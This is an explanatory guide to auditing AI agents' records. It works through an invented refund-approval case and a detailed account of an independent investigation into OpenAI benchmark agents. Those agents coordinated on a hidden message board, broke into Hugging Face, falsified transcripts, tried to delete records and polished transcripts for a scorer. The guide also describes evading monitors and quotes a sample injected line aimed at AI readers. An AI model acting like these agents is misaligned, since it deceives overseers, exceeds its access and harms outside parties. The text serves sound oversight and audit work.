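The auditor can quickly tell some of these explanations apart. Large refunds are about one request in 17, so an outage long enough to lose 60 large refunds should have lost about 1,000 requests in all. If the log lacks 60 large refunds and no small ones, an outage is a poor explanation. The retailer's engineers may still blame an outage, because outages happen and the auditor can't easily rule one out from memory or interviews.

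The 60 may have more than one cause. Suppose 22 fall in one night and the following morning, when about 365 requests are missing altogether. That fits an outage. Another 35 went through a tool that resends failed payments, all after an engineer changed the agent's settings in June. The last three have nothing in common. The auditor would accept the outage as the explanation for the 22, treat the resending tool as a gap in the approval control and check which small refunds used it, and investigate the last three as possible deletions. Those three could matter more than the 35 if an engineer had permission to delete rows and nobody recorded who did so.

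Whatever caused the gap in the log, the auditor still needs evidence that someone approved each of the 60 refunds. If the approval screen keeps its own database, and that database contains 60 matching sign-offs from before the payments, the claim holds and the retailer has only a faulty log. Otherwise, the refunds are exceptions and the claim about "every refund" fails. An honest outage wouldn't change this, because it would explain the missing log entries without showing that anyone approved the payments.

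The missing refunds may also differ from the logged ones. If the same program shows the approval screen and writes the log, a refund that bypasses one will probably bypass the other. The 60 missing refunds are then the ones most likely to lack an approval, so a perfect result on the 12,000 logged refunds is no evidence about them.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

The most detailed public account of outsiders doing this kind of work on AI agents concerns the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, set up a shared message board. About 700 of them went on to attack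 Hugging Face.

The agents had a motive to corrupt the records. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had succeeded. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but many of the agents worked hard to make their transcripts look better. The refund agent has no obvious reason to do this, but it might have one if the retailer scored it on how often its transcripts contained an approval.

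Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research and, according to the version of the report on METR's site by Wijk and colleagues, took part under contract to METR. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
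3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate instances of the models collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how OpenAI ran its own investigation. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13.

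The day before the agreement, METR had published what it thought a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators got six days on site, over three two-day visits. They interviewed nine researchers, and on the last visit they received a nearly complete set of transcripts. They could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too. The investigators also could not query OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each data set.

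The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, except that the investigators could always describe the broad scope and terms of the investigation. Like METR's risk report in May, the public report opens with a statement that it mentions every removal that was important to its conclusions. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. Their private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts.

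### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. The investigators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, plus the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most of those entries were fragments of files. The agents had posted about 63,000 ordinary messages and 6,000 files that the investigators could identify.

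The investigators wrote in a draft report that they could not draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had built the data sets or how complete they were. OpenAI invited them back. They sent a detailed request for broader data but were willing to go ahead without it if they could describe the limits. OpenAI chose that option because reconstructing everything would take substantial extra time.

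On the second visit they learned that OpenAI had found the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To test this method, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, leaving out file fragments, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched harder and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on a larger sample, with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them to the supplied transcripts. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

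Knowledgeable staff, apparently acting in good faith, had selected transcripts that missed most of the activity they were meant to capture. Nothing in the 285 transcripts would have revealed this. The investigators found it because they had a second list, the message board, and worked from that list back to the transcripts. The refund auditor likewise works from the processor's list to the log.

The investigators again wrote the weakness into their draft, and OpenAI again responded with more data. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a single text search for the board's address in ExploitGym runs from July 7 to 13. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they came to about 1,300. An outsider can evaluate a one-line search much more easily than a list of clues that company staff thought relevant. The right to publish a limitation seems to have given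 the investigators most of their bargaining power, and the retailer's auditor should insist on the same right in the engagement letter.

### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

Using the larger set, the investigators drew a new random sample of 100 messages from July 7 to 13 and had an AI model search the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more it identified the agent but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended before the agent sent the message. It could not identify the writer of one. The published breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the activity because many were missing pieces.

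This is good evidence that the transcripts cover the board, although a sample of 100 can't rule out that a few percent are missing. It is much weaker evidence that they cover everything the agents did. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts because they mentioned the board, and the investigators then tested them against the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have been missing from both sets of records. In the refund case, this would be like selecting refunds that passed through the approval screen and checking them against that screen's records.

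Agents also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the same package store, the internal service from which the agents downloaded software. The investigators thought this estimate was consistent with what they had seen but did not check it carefully. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that the other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

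Hugging Face's forensic analysis provided an outside record of the attack. According to The Decoder, it counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Matching a sample of these actions to the transcripts would have tested how fully the transcripts covered the attack. The investigators used Hugging Face's timeline for some technical details, but the main analyses they describe do not include this matching. It would have needed Hugging Face's help and more time than they had.

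The board itself might also have been incomplete. OpenAI copied it on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the package store, so they could probably have deleted or changed messages first. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the period when the agents held those rights. They thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the copy, partly because the agents had little reason to, but could not rule it out.

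The investigators also checked from the transcripts to the board. They compiled about 110,000 apparently distinct messages from the transcripts, well above the number on the board. They thought most of the excess came from messages that agents had tried and failed to post, with some duplicates. That is plausible, but deleted messages would produce the same excess. Tracing a random sample of messages from the transcripts to the board would help distinguish these explanations.

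Two gaps in the records were larger than any the sample could reveal. On July 6, after an outage and a security investigation, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased whatever agents had posted there before. The attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened, so OpenAI had no reason to preserve evidence of it. The investigators' period began on June 26, but they saw only one transcript from before July 6. For the rest, they had OpenAI's attestation that they were missing no critical steps.

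The other gap came at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at once. All eleven agents that the analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. The investigators thought some outside process had probably ended the runs, but they didn't know what it was. In an ordinary audit, the auditor would ask the company's engineers and would want the system record of whatever stopped the agents.

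### Missing times and falsified entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them within the available time and computing power. Agents sometimes learned the real time, for example by asking their computer for the date. The investigators used those moments as fixed points and estimated the times of the other actions by spreading them evenly in between.

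The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The investigators acknowledged that the test favoured stretches of transcript with many known times. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. OpenAI's ability to retrieve these times suggests that the exact times existed somewhere and that the obstacle was cost.

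An error of 12 seconds hardly matters in an attack that lasted days, but times that imprecise would be useless for checking the $640 refund, where Cole's approval came eight seconds before the agent sent the payment request. An auditor can't accept reconstructed times as evidence that one event came before another, so the retailer has to record the times as the events happen.

OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. But the attestation covers only what OpenAI did to the transcripts. Some were missing activity because the agents' working environments had been reset, and others appeared to end early. The agents had also falsified some transcripts.

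In at least 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the set, agents deliberately recorded actions or results that differed from the real ones. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. They think the true share is somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering. Many also tried to change existing entries, but the investigators found no case where this worked.

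The investigators can't exclude subtler falsification, since successful tampering might leave nothing to find. They argue against it because they would expect to see a range of cases, from clumsy tests to skilled forgeries, and saw only the clumsy end. They also found no messages in which agents reported a bigger success, though they did not search the board thoroughly for these. Their argument is reasonable for the week they studied but weaker for the following week, when agents had broken further into OpenAI's systems.

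The most important point for other auditors is that the agents falsified records of tool calls, which the company's software writes. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading of evidence assumes that logs under the company's control can withstand a misbehaving agent. Here some did not, because the agents had gained access to the software that carried out and reported their actions. In at least one case, an agent's reasoning text was better evidence, because the agent had noted there that its test had worked. The agents didn't seem inclined to falsify their reasoning, and a search found no attempts to do so.

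In October, METR concluded that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. The retailer's auditor can apply this by asking whether the refund agent can reach the program that writes its log. If it can, the auditor should trust the log about as much as the agent's own notes until outside records support it.

The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If they had published after the planned two days, they would have described transcripts that were missing most of the attack, and would not have mentioned false entries.

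### Was the investigation independent?

Critics have mostly attacked the study's scope. OpenAI dictated the terms and confined the study to a single week of a two-month episode, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is Greenblatt's boss, told the Times that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems is better evidence of how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

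Others object to OpenAI's control over the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called the result "not exactly a complete study". It also argued, about OpenAI's later assessments, that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what outsiders examine. In an article reported by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The New York Times that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite the owners' trade secrets, and that AI companies could allow the same.

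OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, had supported publication of their report, and would use what it learned to improve future investigations. The record partly supports this. The company extended the two days to six, replaced a poor data set with a good one, and allowed the researchers to publish findings that embarrassed it.

Wijk and colleagues repeated METR's point that it depends on good relations with companies, and wrote that they worried a harsh process might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after the next incident. These concerns affected their judgement while they drafted the report and negotiated over removals. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Cotra told The New York Times that the investigators' view of the incident had "changed in big ways"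 over the six days, and that they did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI controlled the questions, the dates and the supply of evidence, while the investigators controlled the analysis and could report gaps in the evidence. Their positive findings, especially the falsified entries and the large number of agents involved, deserve a good deal of trust because OpenAI had no reason to supply data that made its agents look worse than they were. Their negative findings, such as seeing no successful deletions, deserve less, because records they didn't get could contradict them. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so publishing the two reports on the same day doesn't make either a check on the other.

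Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testimony after a serious incident. Such a body could have demanded the transcripts from after July 13 and perhaps the use of the research model, but it could not have recovered the messages OpenAI erased on July 6. It would also have needed a second list to find out that the first set of transcripts covered less than a third of the attack.

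## Sampling the records and using AI tools to read them

Once the auditor in the invented refund case has a complete list of payments, a computer can compare all 12,060 with the approval log within minutes. The 60 refunds missing from the log need individual attention. For the other 12,000, the comparison shows that an approval entry exists but not that it is genuine. Checking one approval against the company's other systems might take half an hour. Checking all 12,000 would take 6,000 hours, so the auditor checks a sample.

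### How many refunds to check

Suppose that a share p of the 12,000 refunds has no genuine approval. A refund chosen at random is then sound with probability 1 − p, and n refunds chosen at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants n to be large enough that a clean sample would be unlikely if the exception rate were really p. Auditors often take "unlikely" to mean 5%, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

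n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Exception rate to rule out | Refunds affected at that rate | Sample needed if it contains no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 |
| 1% | 120 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 2,995 |

Here, 95% confidence means that if 1% of the approvals were false, fewer than one in twenty random samples of 299 would contain no false approvals. The size of the list hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it. The auditor would also need 299 items from a list of 12 million, but for the 0.1% rate, about 2,650 of the 12,000 would be enough.

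The retailer's claim covers every refund, and a sample of a sensible size can't support it. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false approval among 12,000, the auditor would have to check 11,400 of them. To support the claim, the auditor therefore has to rely mainly on the computer match and on tests of the software that blocks unapproved payments. The auditor can use the sample to estimate an upper limit on how many false approvals got past both.

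One exception would refute the claim, but the insurer would still want to know how many more there might be. With one exception in 299, the highest rate consistent with the result rises from 1% to about 1.6%, or roughly 190 refunds. This limit is the rate at which the auditor would have a 5% chance of finding one exception or none.

A sample of 473 with one exception rules out a 1% exception rate only if the auditor planned from the start to check 473. If the auditor stops at 299 when the sample is clean but extends it to 473 after finding one exception, the retailer gets two chances to pass, and the risk of wrongly ruling out a 1% rate rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

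All this assumes that a random number generator picks the refunds from the right list. If the auditor had drawn 299 refunds from the processor's 12,060 without comparing the two lists, the sample would have had a 78% chance of including at least one of the 60 refunds missing from the retailer's log. A sample drawn from the log itself would have included none of them, whatever its size.

### What reliance on the company's controls saves

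An auditor who has tested the company's controls can check fewer items. Financial auditors work out how many fewer with the audit risk model:

audit risk = risk of error × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance of giving a clean opinion on a claim that is materially wrong. The risk of error is the chance that the company's records contain a material error before the auditor tests them. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss that error.

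Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and treats a 1% rate of false approvals as material. With no evidence about the controls, the auditor assumes that the risk of error is 100%, so detection risk must be 5%, which requires a sample of 299 items. If the auditor tests the approval screen, finds that few people can edit the log, and puts the risk of error at 25%, detection risk can rise to 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. The sample then falls to ln(0.20) / ln(0.99), or 161 items.

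| Assessed risk of error | Allowed detection risk | Items to check | Audit risk if the controls turn out to be worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 299 | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 230 | 10% |
| 25% | 20% | 161 | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 69 | 50% |

At half an hour per refund, checking 161 items instead of 299 saves 69 hours. If the tests of controls took 30 hours, the net saving is 39 hours. Reliance saves much more when the auditor has to rule out a lower rate. For 0.1%, the sample falls from 2,995 to 1,609, which saves almost 700 hours.

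The saving disappears if the records are unreliable. Suppose the auditor finishes the 161 checks and then learns that an engineer could have edited the approval table at any time during the year without leaving a trace. The auditor no longer has a basis for the 25%, and the 161 checks alone leave a 20% risk of missing the errors. The auditor has to check another 138 refunds, for a total of 299, and the 30 hours spent on the controls were wasted. Even 299 checks are enough only if the auditor can compare each approval with something the engineer could not edit.

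The model has two weaknesses that matter for agents. The 25% is the auditor's judgement, and nobody has measured how often agents' approval records are wrong when the controls look sound. The model also multiplies the two risks, which assumes that a failure of the controls doesn't affect the auditor's tests. But a software fault that lets a refund skip the approval screen may also write "approved: yes" in the log, so the tests may be most likely to miss errors when the controls have failed.

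### Readers who miss violations and records that hide them

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor recognises every exception, but people who read long records miss some. If a reader misses one in five, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the auditor needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.008), or 373 items, to rule it out.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made the same correction in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* when planning how many transcripts to read. To rule out a 5% violation rate, they needed 59 transcripts with a perfect reader, about 75 with a person who catches 80% of violations, and about 120 with an AI tool that catches half. These figures assume that people check everything the reader flags and discard the false alarms. Without that check, some clean transcripts would count as violations, and the sample would have to be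 much larger.

No sample size corrects for records that someone has falsified to look clean. If an engineer forged both the approval and the sign-in record, the reader's chance of noticing is zero, and the formula divides by ln(1), which is also zero. An auditor could read all 12,000 refunds and find nothing. Auditors have to catch forgeries in other ways, such as comparing the records with ones the engineer couldn't reach or asking Dana Cole whether she remembers approving a $4,000 refund at 11 p.m.

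### Rare events and linked runs

Random samples are poor at finding rare, severe events. If a fraudster obtained 12 large refunds during the year, a random sample of 299 would miss all of them about three times in four. Auditors therefore also select items by risk. In the refund case, these might include:

- every refund above $5,000
- approvals that an employee gave within three seconds of the request
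- approvals by employees who were not on shift
- refunds from the days after an engineer changed the agent's settings
- pairs of refunds just under $500 to the same customer, which are not on the list of large refunds at all

The auditor can't reliably generalize from these items to the rest. If 8 of 400 risky refunds lack a real approval, that doesn't mean 2% of all refunds do. The simplest approach is to check all 400, then check a random sample of 299 from the other 11,600 to estimate an upper limit on the share of those that lack a real approval.

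Linked runs cause a different problem, because one fault can affect many of them at once. Thousands of the refund agent's runs share one model, one set of instructions and one approval screen. Suppose the approval check failed completely on four days, when the agent paid about 130 large refunds. A random sample of 299 large refunds from the whole year would include at least one of those 130 about 96% of the time. An auditor might find it more convenient to read every large refund from nine days, which is also about 300 refunds. But that sample is effectively nine observations, so it has less than a 10% chance of including any of the four bad days.

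A year's sample also gives little evidence about a short period. If one version of the settings was in force for two weeks, about 11 of the 299 refunds would come from those weeks. Eleven clean refunds are consistent with an exception rate of up to 24% for that version, so an auditor who suspects a problem with that version has to sample its refunds separately.

Runs can also influence each other directly, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did through their message board. An auditor who finds an agent communicating with others should examine those agents' runs too, and shouldn't treat the next transcript on the list as an independent draw.

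### How the Hugging Face investigators used AI readers

An auditor can match approvals to payments without reading transcripts, but checking a claim such as "the agent never tried to get around the approval screen" requires reading them. At 25,000 tokens per request, the transcripts of all 12,060 large refunds come to about 300 million tokens. If an AI model cost $4 per million tokens, it could read them all for about $1,200, but determining how much the auditor can trust the results is harder.

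In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which managed large groups of other agents. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need about 100 hours to read two million. The agents' reading used most of the $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI also raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute and removed safety filters that had at first interfered with the analysis. Without the developer's help, an auditor's AI agents might have refused to read about hacking.

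The agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as tampering with transcripts or trying to alert a human. For each stretch of text, the model listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The write-ups came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but for three of the searches they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

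They found several kinds of error:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- The search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which between three and six were real.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

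GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model as a reader would have been a useful check, but it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor.

They thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI. That seems a good reason to use AI readers and to trust some of their findings more than others. A person can check an AI reader's report of a falsified command by opening the transcript, but can't check a report that it found almost nothing without knowing how much it misses.

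### How accurate AI readers are

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured this, with widely varying results. Mohl and colleagues built AI scanners to find four kinds of flaw, such as leaked answers, in the tests that developers use to measure agents. They ran each scanner on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared the results with human labels. The best combination of scanner and model caught 93% of the flaws. The worst caught 17%, and only about one in eight of the flaws it reported was real.

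These figures are rough. The worst result is based on only ten confirmed violations, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 46%. Human reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling the test transcripts, which may have made the scanners look better than they were. On the other hand, neither model was its developer's strongest, and the researchers made little effort to tune the scanners.

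Scanners do worse when the evidence lies outside the transcript. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, where an agent cheats the scoring of its task. A detector that read only transcripts was 36% accurate at telling whether an agent had cheated or merely could have. Their own system, which used records from the software that ran the test, was 96% accurate. They stood to gain from comparing it with a weak detector, but missing evidence is a plausible explanation for the gap, because a transcript doesn't show everything the surrounding software did. In the refund case, the auditor should therefore give the scanner the approval screen's entries along with the transcripts.

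Comparing runs also helps AI tools detect cheating. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, a 2026 test on 517 human-verified runs, GPT-5.2 detected 63% of reward hacks when it saw groups of runs together and 45% when it read each run alone. It was worse at detecting cheating that can only be recognized in context than cheating visible in the code itself.

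*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that AI monitors' miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and that the models that missed more often raised fewer false alarms. An auditor who chooses the tool with the fewest false alarms to save staff time may therefore be choosing the one that misses the most.

Other studies measure how often an AI reader's labels agree with people's, and the results look much better. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 88.0% of labels for agents' errors, while two humans agreed with each other on 86.8%. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), the figures were 95.7% and 92.6%, on 25 transcripts. But two readers who rarely mark an error will agree most of the time even if they mark errors at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. In *AlphaDiana*,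 kappa was only 0.54 between the model and the humans, and 0.47 between the humans. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which used a weaker open model to label steps in eight runs, reported kappas between 0.11 and 0.43 for four kinds of behaviour.

The study closest to the refund case is *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), on customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Two trained assistants labelled 500 chats without seeing the AI's labels. The AI's accuracy was above 85% on every measure, and kappa was above 0.8. The AI did worse where a person could infer something the chat did not record. This is good evidence that an AI can label ordinary customer chats, but weaker evidence that it can find rare violations, because if 1% of refunds break a rule, a tool that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

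Reading every refund can partly make up for a tool that misses some violations. If the tool caught half of all false approvals and its misses were random, five false approvals would all escape it only about 3% of the time. Reading a sample of 299 refunds perfectly can rule out only 120 or more false approvals. But the tool's misses are not random. When Mohl and colleagues ran the same scanner with two models, the models disagreed in consistent ways. For example, GPT-5.4 classified a customer's ordinary remarks in a test conversation as leaked answers, but Sonnet 4.6 didn't. A tool that misreads one kind of false approval will probably miss every case of it.

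### Validating an AI reader before relying on it

An auditor therefore has to measure a tool's errors on the kind of record the tool will read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes current practice at METR, Britain's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and other organisations. Much of the refund audit procedure below draws on that paper.

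1. The auditor writes down what counts as a violation, with examples, and adjusts the tool on one set of transcripts. The auditor then stops changing it and tests it on another set.
2. The auditor plants violations in copies of real transcripts, without telling whoever runs the tool which ones. Some have no approval, and others have an approval that came after the payment, covered a smaller amount or was really an automatic reply. A few should contain a customer message addressed to the reader, such as "this refund has already passed audit", because AI readers sometimes start acting on a transcript instead of judging it.
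3. Two people reread a random selection of transcripts without seeing the tool's verdicts. The selection must include transcripts that the tool did not flag, or nobody will learn what it misses.
4. A second model, from a different developer, reads the same transcripts. People look at anything that either model flags.
5. The audit report gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each kind of violation, with their ranges, the model version and the instructions. If the model changes, the auditor repeats the tests.

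Planted cases are necessary because real ones are scarce. Mohl and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 100 confirmed violations to measure a miss rate usefully. If 1% of refunds were violations, people would have to read about 10,000 refunds to find that many. METR (2025) had no transcripts with known answers to test its AI monitors on, so it built a collection of manually reviewed ones, some natural and some in which it had prompted the bad behaviour.

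But planted cases can be too easy to detect. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the answers, the agents often did the task honestly anyway, and the transcripts rarely contained clear evidence of the leak. The scanners caught nearly all the agents that had been told to reveal their access, but real agents seldom reveal it.

The second model should come from another developer because a model may favour text written by itself or similar models, and because copies of one model miss the same things. In one of Mohl and colleagues' tests, two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed much more closely than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that two different models agreed on 91% of labels, but they could both have been wrong about some of those labels. Only the people or the planted cases would reveal such errors.

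The strength of the final conclusion depends heavily on how realistic the planted cases are. Suppose the tool catches 85 of 100 planted cases, so its true catch rate is probably at least 78%. It then reads all 12,000 logged refunds and flags 240, all of which people find to be false alarms. If the planted cases resemble real ones and the tool's misses are random, the chance that it missed two false approvals is at most 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%. That comes close to supporting a claim about every refund. If the planted cases are unrealistic, the auditor can rely only on the refunds that people reread. Finding no false approvals in a sample of 299 from the 11,760 unflagged refunds rules out a rate of 1%, but there could still be more than 100 false approvals. The report should give both figures.

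Tools that help reviewers read records are useful even when they can't support strong statistical conclusions. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that puts an AI's judgements on a timeline of a long run, so that a reviewer can open the original text behind each one. The paper acknowledges that the tool doesn't make up for having too few observations to draw statistical conclusions. Reading one attempted bypass in detail helps a reviewer understand it, but doesn't show how many others there were.

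### What the PCAOB's rules add

Financial auditors already run software over whole sets of transactions, for example to compare every sale with a payment. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) cover this kind of work, which the board calls technology-assisted analysis. The rule on outside records that pass through the company is part of the same amendments and took effect at the same time.

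PCAOB standards let an auditor test specific items, a representative sample, or all items. The older standards had detailed rules for samples but did not specify what to do about items that stood out when the auditor tested specific items or all items. The amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate such items. So if a tool flags 240 refunds in the refund audit, the auditor can't look into 20 and assume the rest are false alarms.

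An auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes must also achieve each of them, and this includes reading records with an AI tool. An auditor might first run a tool over the refunds to see where the risks lie. A tool that misses half the violations is still helpful for that. If the auditor later cites the same run as evidence that no false approvals exist, the tool must be good enough for that purpose too, and its usefulness in finding risks doesn't establish that it is.

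The rules do not require the auditor to measure a tool's error rates. The board states that the amendments do not address matters specific to artificial intelligence, or how an audit firm decides whether its tools are suitable. An auditor could therefore comply with the amendments while using an AI reader that nobody had tested on any known violation.

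## Writing the report, and who answers if it is wrong

An insurer who reads the refund report will probably never see the log, so the report has to state how much the auditor found out as well as whether the claim held. Financial auditors do this with four forms of conclusion: a clean opinion and three departures from it. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* and the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)* describe the same three departures. ISAE 3000, which would more likely govern the refund audit, applies the four forms to subjects other than financial statements.

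| Conclusion | Meaning | When it fits the refund audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, or unqualified | The claim is right in every important respect | The auditor carried out every necessary test and found no unapproved refund |
| Qualified | The claim is right except for one stated matter | The problem is serious but confined, such as two nights of lost approvals |
| Adverse | The claim is wrong | The exceptions are too serious or too widespread for "except for" to be honest |
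| No opinion, or disclaimer | The auditor cannot tell | The retailer deleted most of the year's approvals before the audit began |

An auditor who proves that a claim contains an error gives a qualified or adverse conclusion. If there is a gap in the evidence, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion or none. Under AS 3105, an auditor who believes the claim is materially wrong may not disclaim an opinion for that reason.

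Who caused the gap also matters. If a fire destroyed some records, the auditor weighs how important they were. If the company significantly limited the audit, the auditor should ordinarily give no opinion. That seems right, since a company that blocks a test may know what the test would find. Routine deletion can count against the company too. Under AS 3105, the auditor has reason to qualify or disclaim an opinion when evidence once existed but is no longer available because of a retention policy. That part of the standard covers matters with an uncertain outcome, such as a pending lawsuit, but the same reasoning applies to agent logs.

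The refund claim is hard to fit into this scheme. One unapproved refund makes it false, but two competent auditors could disagree about whether the conclusion should be qualified or adverse. If the auditor knows exactly what went wrong and can show that it happened only once, a qualified conclusion that describes the refund is probably more useful to the insurer. If the auditor can't show how far the problem extends, the conclusion should be adverse.

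Under AS 3105, a qualified opinion should contain "except" or "exception", because the PCAOB considers "subject to" too weak. The exception must also concern the possible effect on the claim. If the auditor could not see two nights of records, the opinion should say "except for any unapproved refunds we might have found in the missing records". "Except for our lack of access to two nights of records" is unacceptable, because the reader has to guess why the access mattered.

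### The refund conclusion in three versions

Suppose the parties agreed on reasonable assurance, and the auditor found no problems when testing the approval screen and the 12,000 logged refunds. The auditor's conclusion then depends on the other 60 refunds.

In the first version, the retailer explains them. The log was offline on two nights, but the approval screen has its own database, which contains a named employee's sign-off for each of the 60 before payment. The auditor can give a clean conclusion:

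> In our opinion, a named employee approved every refund above $500 before the retailer paid it. The retailer's log omitted 60 of the 12,060 refunds because it was offline on two nights. We found the approvals for those 60 in a separate database.

The sign-offs justify this conclusion, whatever caused the gap in the log.

In the second version, nobody can find approvals for the 60 or explain why the log lacks them. The engagement letter counts a refund with no surviving approval record as an exception, so the conclusion is adverse:

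> In our opinion, the retailer's claim is not correct. Its payment processor paid 12,060 refunds above $500, and we found no approval for 60 of them. The retailer could not explain why its log omitted these refunds, so we cannot rule out that the same cause affected other entries.

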